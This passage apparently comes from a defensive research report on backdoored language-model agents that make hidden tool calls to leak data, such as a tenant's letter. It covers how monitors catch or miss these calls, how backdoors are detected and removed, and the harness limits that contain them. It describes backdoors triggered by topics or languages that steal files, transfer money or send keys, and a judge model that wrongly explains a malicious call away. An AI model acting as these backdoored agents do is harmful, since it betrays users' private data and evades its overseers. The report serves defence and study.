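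Small set-up choices can matter more than the overall design. In an earlier test by Pallakonda and colleagues, a judge set to sample more randomly caught 73% of malicious calls and wrongly flagged 29% of legitimate ones. A judge that is too small can also do harm. The 0.8B model overrode the classifier on two malicious calls, and in one case its output wrongly described the call as involving no credentials or outside address.

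A correct verdict may come with a bad explanation. The 2B model blocked one malicious call but cited a destination that wasn't in the call. Its confidence scores were also unreliable, at 0.0 for one correct block and 0.95 for two others. Reviewers should look at the call itself before the model's explanation or score.

#### Whether people do better

A classifier can catch dangerous calls more reliably than a person who is asked to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, which uses a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

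The testers may have been less careful than usual because they knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects. However, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic sells the product and wants people to leave auto mode on, but the study's unusual setting doesn't easily explain such a wide gap. The company still advises users to review actions themselves when they involve important changes to live systems. This is sensible because a person who sees three requests a week can review each one more carefully than a person who sees 50 in an afternoon.

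### The weights

Monitoring catches a hidden call only when the agent makes it. Anyone who has the weights can look for the backdoor beforehand.

One of the methods Pallakonda and colleagues tested is to run the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely outputs more common. A model gives each possible next token i a score z_i and picks it with probability

P(i) ∝ exp(z_i / T)

where T is the temperature. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than another at T = 1 is only about 32 times less likely at T = 2. A whole tool call consists of many tokens, but the principle is the same: behaviour that the trigger normally holds back begins to leak out without it.

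At a sampling temperature of 2, the backdoored models made the hidden upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests that lacked the trigger. Clean models with similar training never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. Pallakonda and colleagues could separate the two groups perfectly by flagging any model that made the upload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials.

But the researchers already knew which call to look for. A real defender would need a monitor to recognise it. The researchers suggest using their classifier for this but did not test it. Even their full monitor flags 1.73% of legitimate calls, nearly as often as the backdoor leaks. A defender would probably have to look for something the flagged calls share, such as a recurring address.

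#### Comparing the model with a clean one

Their other method measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. For each block of weights, they compared the spread of values before and after training using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_before(x) − F_after(x)|

where F(x) is the share of weights no larger than x. They took the largest D anywhere in the model.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
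|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The clean 8B model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B one, so no fixed value of D can separate clean models from poisoned ones. The defender has to train a clean model in the same way as the suspect and compare the two. After the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. With only one clean model of each size, it's hard to know how much of a 25% difference could be chance.

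A site that distributes models would have the resources to train the comparison model, but it would have to trust the publisher's account of how the suspect model was trained, which a dishonest publisher could misstate. In the experiment, the clean model also learned from the clean half of the suspect model's data, which the site would probably not have.

#### Looking for the trigger

Other methods don't need a clean twin. Khilar's search of the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first among the candidates for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each less than a tenth the size of the smaller SilentCall model. The approach also suits trigger phrases better than trigger topics, which may have no particular token to find.

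Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduces research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to Matsuoka, the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for text that recurs in them, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the backdoor action. In one test with backdoors that produced insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. Matsuoka warns that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and a date is such a trigger.

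A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for topics on which a suspect model's internal activity is unusually hard to match. One backdoor responded to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Two of 518 groups of prompts stood out sharply, though neither met the trigger condition: prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise. If this carries over to agents, someone testing the tenant's agent might get a warning from letters about rent in general, even if they never thought to test rent disputes.

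Matsuoka also describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, they separated triggered from ordinary cases almost perfectly, even without information about the trigger. The result may not hold for other model families. The firm behind the tenant's agent could use such a classifier if it runs the model itself. A customer of a hosted model has no access to the internal activity, so it has to rely on the provider or watch the calls.

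## Removing a backdoor and limiting what it can reach

An owner who suspects that an agent's model has a backdoor can replace the model with a clean one, if one is available, or try to train the backdoor out of the weights. The owner can also limit what the agent's calls can reach, to protect the system even if the model still has a backdoor.

These aims affect different parts of the risk. For a single run,

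P(harmful call gets out) = P(backdoor remains) × P(trigger appears) × P(agent makes the call) × P(nothing blocks it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Removal lowers the first factor, and limits lower the last.

### Further training on clean data

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on examples that don't contain it. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 on BadAgent, their own attack. They implanted backdoors in three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, then trained them on separate, clean data for the same tasks. In half the tests, the defender also knew which layers the attacker had changed and could retrain those layers.

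| Task | Defender knows the layers | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system commands | Yes | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Operating-system commands | No | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Web shopping | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Web shopping | No | 95.4% | 94.4% |

These are averages over the three models, and no single model's rate fell below 90%. Changes this small in either direction are probably noise.

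A likely reason is that the clean examples never contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues used old models and fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of weights, but newer studies had similar results. Clean fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted, and reinforcement learning barely affected Kerkoporta.

### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

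A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method for defenders who don't:

1. The model arrives with the attacker's backdoor, A, which the defender knows nothing about.
2. The defender trains in a second backdoor, B, with a trigger and an action of the defender's choice.
3. The defender trains B away again, using examples in which B's trigger appears and the agent does only what the user asked.

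The hope is that A and B rely on some of the same machinery in the model, so that removing B also disables A.

Huang and colleagues tried 115 pairs of backdoors on Qwen3-8B, in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. A and B always had different triggers and different actions, since a defender who could copy either from A would already know too much. B failed to take hold in 15 pairs. The other 100 turned out as follows after the second step:

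| What happened to A | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted (its trigger still had an effect, but A's own action had gone) | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |

The abstract gives the erasure rate as about 56% "across 115 experiments", but that is the rate among the 100 pairs in which B worked. Across all 115, it is 49%. The researchers counted A as erased if its success rate was 5% or lower, so an "erased" A may still act occasionally.

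The third step removed most of what was left. In one version, the agent learned to continue the user's task when B's trigger appeared, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent learned to acknowledge B's trigger and decline the action, and A's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. However, these 40 runs over-represent backdoors that had not persisted through the second step, so they provide less evidence about those that had.

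It is also unclear how much the second backdoor, B, contributes to the result, because Huang and colleagues describe no run in which a backdoored model received the same amount of clean training without a second backdoor. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that clean training alone would do little, but they used older models and mostly changed fewer weights. The method at least did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, where success fell by about four percentage points in the first version of the third step.

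#### Rerouting

In one pair that Huang and colleagues classed as rerouted, A sent out a file when the user's request was in Chinese, and B transferred money when the request was in Japanese. If A is fully rerouted, a request in Chinese leads to a money transfer instead of a stolen file.

The backdoors' design probably explains this. Each one made the agent write a fixed phrase announcing the trigger before it acted, and all the language triggers shared the same phrase. Training in B changed what the agent did after writing that phrase, so any other trigger that produced the phrase now led to B's action. B's action took over at least half of the time in six of the ten rerouted pairs with the same kind of trigger, but in only two of the nine with different kinds. When the triggers were of the same kind, A's own action never persisted. A defender can't use this effect without knowing what kind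 of trigger to match.

In the other 11 rerouted pairs, the agent still recognised A's trigger but usually didn't take B's action either. The label "rerouted" therefore covers both nearly harmless cases and cases in which one harmful action has replaced another.

A defender would choose a harmless action for B, such as writing a line in a log. Rerouting would then be a good outcome, and the unexpected log line might lead the owner to A's trigger. The paper describes the defensive backdoor this way, but in its experiments B's actions came from the same list as A's, which included deleting files and changing a password. The results may also depend on the announcing phrase. SilentCall's replies never mention its hidden upload, and nobody has tried this method on it.

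#### Several backdoors in one model

Huang and colleagues also trained two to four backdoors into the same model and then added an unrelated one. This erased 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when a model started with only one. The increase in survival came mostly from backdoors that were rerouted or weakened rather than left intact.

Unlearning the added backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, which also cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%). One exception was a backdoor that transferred money in response to French, which still succeeded every time after the defender unlearned a trigger based on network addresses. An owner who finds and removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the model is clean.

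#### Traces inside the model

A backdoor that no longer acts may still leave traces. Huang and colleagues looked for them with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the model's internal state at each layer makes it more likely to write. Before the treatment, words about the trigger dominated the later layers whenever the trigger appeared. Afterward, words from the ordinary answer dominated, but some trigger-related words remained among the top ten.

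The unlearning runs also showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. After learning to decline B's action, the agent still announced B's trigger every time in the three models that Huang and colleagues checked for this.

These traces are hard to interpret. The paper illustrates them with one backdoor and does not test whether later training could make a model that recognizes the trigger act on it again. The traces are also of little use to a defender, because the researchers set up the lens with text that included the original trigger.

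### Why the owner can't confirm that removal worked

Huang and colleagues measured A's success rate by giving the model A's trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. The defender can check only that B has gone, which is weak evidence that A has gone too. B's action disappeared completely in 37 of the 40 unlearning runs and almost completely in the other three, but A's success rate stayed at 5% or more in five of the 40.

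Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and applies the method. If it fails as often as it did in those 40 runs, the chance that a working backdoor remains is

0.10 × 5/40 ≈ 1.3%

This reduction is useful, but it relies on a failure rate from other backdoors in a single 8-billion-parameter model and on the 10%, which was a guess. None of it comes from evidence about the owner's own model.

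The failure rate could be quite different for another backdoor. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five of their most persistent backdoors with training examples written by a different model. The rebuilt backdoors worked every time at first, like the originals, but adding B now erased four of the five. How well a backdoor works is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to remove. Huang and colleagues also cite research on backdoors designed to survive further training, which their experiments did not include.

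Running a detector before and after the treatment would help if the detector raised an alarm the first time. If it found nothing either time, the owner would learn very little.

### Limits that work even if the model is unsafe

Limits on what an agent can reach are easier to test than the removal of a backdoor because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. An engineer can write a forbidden call by hand, pass it to the harness as if the model had produced it, and check whether the harness blocks it. If it does, it will also block the same call from a backdoor.

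Limits on what a backdoored agent can reach work only if software outside the model enforces them. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested warnings that the model reads but nothing enforces. The models had no backdoor, but an attacker had given them a malicious tool. Without a warning, they went along with the tool in 90.6% of trials. A label telling them to inspect the tool's code first, and not to use the tool if they couldn't, reduced this to 9.4%. When the attacker also planted a false memory that the user had approved the tool, the rate rose to 61.7%. Han concludes that such labels can't replace permissions or sandboxing. The labels would probably be even less reliable with a model that someone has trained to misbehave.

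*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as hostile and checks each action against formal rules before it runs. Its security guarantee holds only if the agent can't act without passing the check.

#### Approved destinations

The harness or the network can compare the address in each call with a list of approved services and block anything else. These attacks rely on the harness executing any well-formed call, and the check stops it from doing so when the server is unknown. The hidden calls in Back-Reveal and in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments would have failed because they had to reach an attacker's server.

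Someone has to maintain the list of approved services, and the agent can't use a new service until that person has approved it. This is a small burden for an agent that does one job. For one that reads thousands of websites, a list strict enough to offer much protection would also block much of its work. An outdated list can also be dangerous, for example if it still includes a service the company no longer uses or checks.

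A list of approved addresses restricts which services an agent can contact, but not who can read the data sent there. If an owner approves a storage company because the firm keeps its files there, an attacker with an account at the same company could receive data through it. An approved service can also pass data on, as one company in the Dragos study did. And the list can't stop a backdoor from favouring one approved translator over another.

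#### Narrow and short-lived permissions

The harm argument also depends on the agent acting with permissions that someone granted for other purposes. An owner can make this less likely by granting access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes what can go wrong when an agent has too much access. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

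Narrow permissions limit how much a backdoor can expose. At the firm whose server held a key to 40,000 customers' letters, 200 triggered runs, each with a 1% chance of success, would probably expose them all. If the firm replaces the key with a pass that opens only the letter the agent is working on, the same runs would expose two letters on average.

Short credential lifetimes help against thieves who are slow to act, like whoever shared one of the Dragos links weeks after the researchers planted it, but they do little against a program that uses the credential immediately.

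These limits require extra administration, and tasks fail when someone sets them too tightly. The software must also check permissions at every call. The agencies warn that if it checks only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

Owners can also divide permissions between agents. If they gave the two tools that Back-Reveal needs to different agents, neither agent could leak the stored information alone. But the agents usually have to exchange text to be useful, and the information could leak through that exchange.

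Even with all these limits, a hidden call can still contain the tenant's letter, which her agent has to read.

#### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Many tools need a password or key, but it doesn't have to be in the model's context. The model can request a call without the key, and separate software can add the key just before the call goes out. A backdoor can't send out a key that was never in the agent's context or in a file the agent could open.

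This also weakens the premise about permissions, since a stolen key gives an attacker access long after the task has ended. If the software always attaches the owner's key, calls to an approved service go to the owner's account, which makes it harder for the agent to send data to an attacker's account with the same company.

The owner has to build or buy the separate software that holds the keys, and storing them all there makes it a valuable target. The agent can also misuse a key without seeing it. If the key permits deletion and the software attaches it to every request, a hidden request to delete a customer's letters will succeed. Security specialists call the software in this case a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that someone else tricks into using its authority. Separate software therefore works best when the keys have narrow permissions.

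#### Approval for consequential calls

An owner can require a person to approve certain calls before they run. This changes two conditions the attack relies on, because the harness no longer executes those calls automatically and the person sees more than the final answer.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend requiring human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which calls need approval. Otherwise, a backdoored model could classify its own hidden call as routine.

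Approving requests takes time and attention, and Anthropic's paid testers became less careful as the requests continued. The agencies' example of requiring approval for outgoing data is therefore hard to apply to a translation agent, which sends data out on every job. If a firm asked its customers to approve each translation, they would soon click "yes" out of habit. The firm would do better to ask only when a call is unusual, for instance when it sends much more data than the letter contains.

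Even a careful person can approve a hidden call that looks like part of the task. For example, someone asked to approve sending a German letter to a well-known translation company has no reason to refuse, even if the agent has already sent the letter to a different translation company.

#### Rules on where data may flow

A list of destinations applies to all data equally, but an owner may want to let the agent send a search term to a search engine and a private letter only to a translator. Software can enforce this by attaching to each piece of data the set of services that may receive it. Call this set R. If the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, only services that may receive both can receive the result:

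R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The harness allows a call only if all the data in it is allowed to go to the call's destination. If the letter may go only to the translation company, an email that quotes the letter may go only there too.

Data can still pass into later steps, memory and other agents, but it moves less freely because its restrictions move with it. For the restrictions to last between sessions, the agent's memory has to store them with the data.

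It is hard to know what information a call contains, because a language model reads its whole context before it writes anything, and software can't easily tell which parts influenced a sentence. The safe assumption is that everything the agent writes after opening the letter may reveal something from it. The harness would then block even a search for "notice periods in Germany", which the tenant might well want. A less strict rule would allow the search, but would also let through any information that a backdoor had hidden in its wording.

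Designers can reduce this problem by taking some decisions away from the model. Han describes two systems that do this. CaMeL takes the order of steps and the movement of data out of the language model's control, and Progent writes permissions as rules about tool names and inputs. Researchers usually discuss these systems as defences against prompt injection, and Huang and colleagues list CaMeL among the defences they have yet to study with backdoored agents.

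Data-flow rules also don't prevent the agent from misusing the flows they permit. If the letter may go to the translation company, the rules won't stop the agent from sending it there twice, or from adding the tenant's earlier messages unless those messages have their own restrictions.

#### Attested hardware for routers

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, an API router whose operator can't read or change the tool calls that pass through it. The part that handles the text runs in an enclave, an isolated area that the rest of the computer can't read or modify. The hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the program in the enclave. A small program on the customer's side compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of a published version the customer trusts, and sends nothing until the two match. The trusted part has only 851 lines of code, so it is feasible to check the published version.

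Xie and colleagues tested four kinds of attack by a router's operator: altering a tool call, replacing a software package with a malicious one, doing either of these only under certain conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them all.

AEGIS adds little delay. It added 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, compared with 3.7 for the same program without the enclave, while the model took about a second to answer. For a 4-megabyte request, it added 183 milliseconds. The customer also has to check each new version of the enclave program, or trust someone else to do it.

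The operator can still see the size and timing of messages. Xie and colleagues cite research showing that an observer can sometimes reconstruct a model's reply from this information. AEGIS restricts which model providers can receive the text, but it doesn't control where the agent's own tools send data afterwards.

AEGIS rules out the router as the source of a hidden call and prevents a malicious operator from imitating a backdoor. But if the backdoor is in the model, AEGIS defeats none of the four premises.

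### The translation agent with these limits

Suppose the firm behind the tenant's agent applies all these limits. The agent can contact only one translation company. It can open only the letter the tenant selects, and separate software attaches the firm's key. The harness limits how many calls the agent may make for each letter and asks the tenant before allowing an unusually large call. The backdoor is still in the model and still acts on letters about rent disputes.

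| What the hidden call tries to do | Result without limits | Result with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Send the letter to an unknown server | The attacker gets the letter | The harness blocks the call |
| Send the tenant's tax returns anywhere | The returns leave her computer | The agent can't open them |
| Send out the key to other customers' letters | The attacker can read 40,000 letters | The agent has no key to send |
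| Send the letter to the approved company a second time | The firm pays twice | The same, up to the limit on calls |
| Add the tenant's earlier messages to the approved call | The company learns more than it needs | The same, unless a data-flow rule or the size check stops it |
| Change a date in the letter before sending it | The translation is wrong | The same |

The backdoor in the last row changes the answer, so it isn't a Thought-Attack, but the same tool call makes it possible. None of these limits checks whether the translation is correct.

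If the attacker controls the approved translation company, the limits protect the tenant's other files but not her letter, because the attacker receives it through the approved call and needs no hidden one. An honest company can also change its owner or terms after the firm approves it, so the approval needs regular review.

The limits also make the agent less useful. If the tenant asks it to look up the section of German law that her landlord cites, the harness will block the lookup unless the firm has approved a legal database. Each service the firm approves gives a hidden call another place to send data.

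The firm could go further and remove the translation tool. The agent is a language model and can probably translate an ordinary letter, so it may not need an outside service. The list of destinations would then be empty, and no tool call could send the letter out. The translation might be worse, particularly with a small model, and the firm would have to run the model where it has no other network access. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a private letter.

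### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to an announcement by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. It includes most of the limits above:

- **Tools:** allow only approved tools and versions, verify them regularly, and log how the agent uses them.
- **Permissions:** give each agent the minimum it needs for its task, and don't let it change its own permissions.
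- **Credentials:** replace permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is complete.
- **Separation:** use different agents for different functions, and control what passes between them.

The guidance is less helpful on where a model came from. The agencies recommend getting outside components from trusted sources, keeping a register of them, and asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of everything a product contains. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. Like comparing hashes, such a proof can reveal that an intruder altered a stored model, but not that its publisher planted a backdoor. The agencies briefly mention that poisoned training data can degrade or bias an agent's decisions, but they don't explain how a buyer could check for a hidden trigger. They give no measurements of how well their recommendations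 work or what they cost.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list of ten risks for agents, three of which are especially relevant to hidden calls. Microsoft summarises the entry on tool misuse as covering legitimate tools that an agent combines unsafely or uses on ambiguous instructions, and the entry on identity and privilege abuse as covering inherited credentials and delegated trust. The supply-chain entry comes closest to covering model provenance. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as covering threats that include compromised tools and prompts, and OWASP's example is an attack through a connection to GitHub, a site where developers store code. A backdoored model seems to belong in the same category, although it is compromised before the agent starts.

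NIST has not yet finished its detailed advice. In its January request for information, NIST (2026) noted that some organisations already give agents minimal permissions and use "zero trust" designs, which check each request instead of trusting anything inside the network. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists training data and model weights among the components the overlays may address. The page was last updated on 20 October 2026, when the project changed its name to follow an executive order, and it lists no finished overlay for agents. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, the volume on agents is planned as the last of five, and NIST intends to finalise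 the whole series in 2027.

The six national agencies advise that, until standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. A library that followed this advice could still have an agent translate its opening hours. The tenant's letter about a rent dispute is sensitive, so a firm that followed the advice would not offer her the service.
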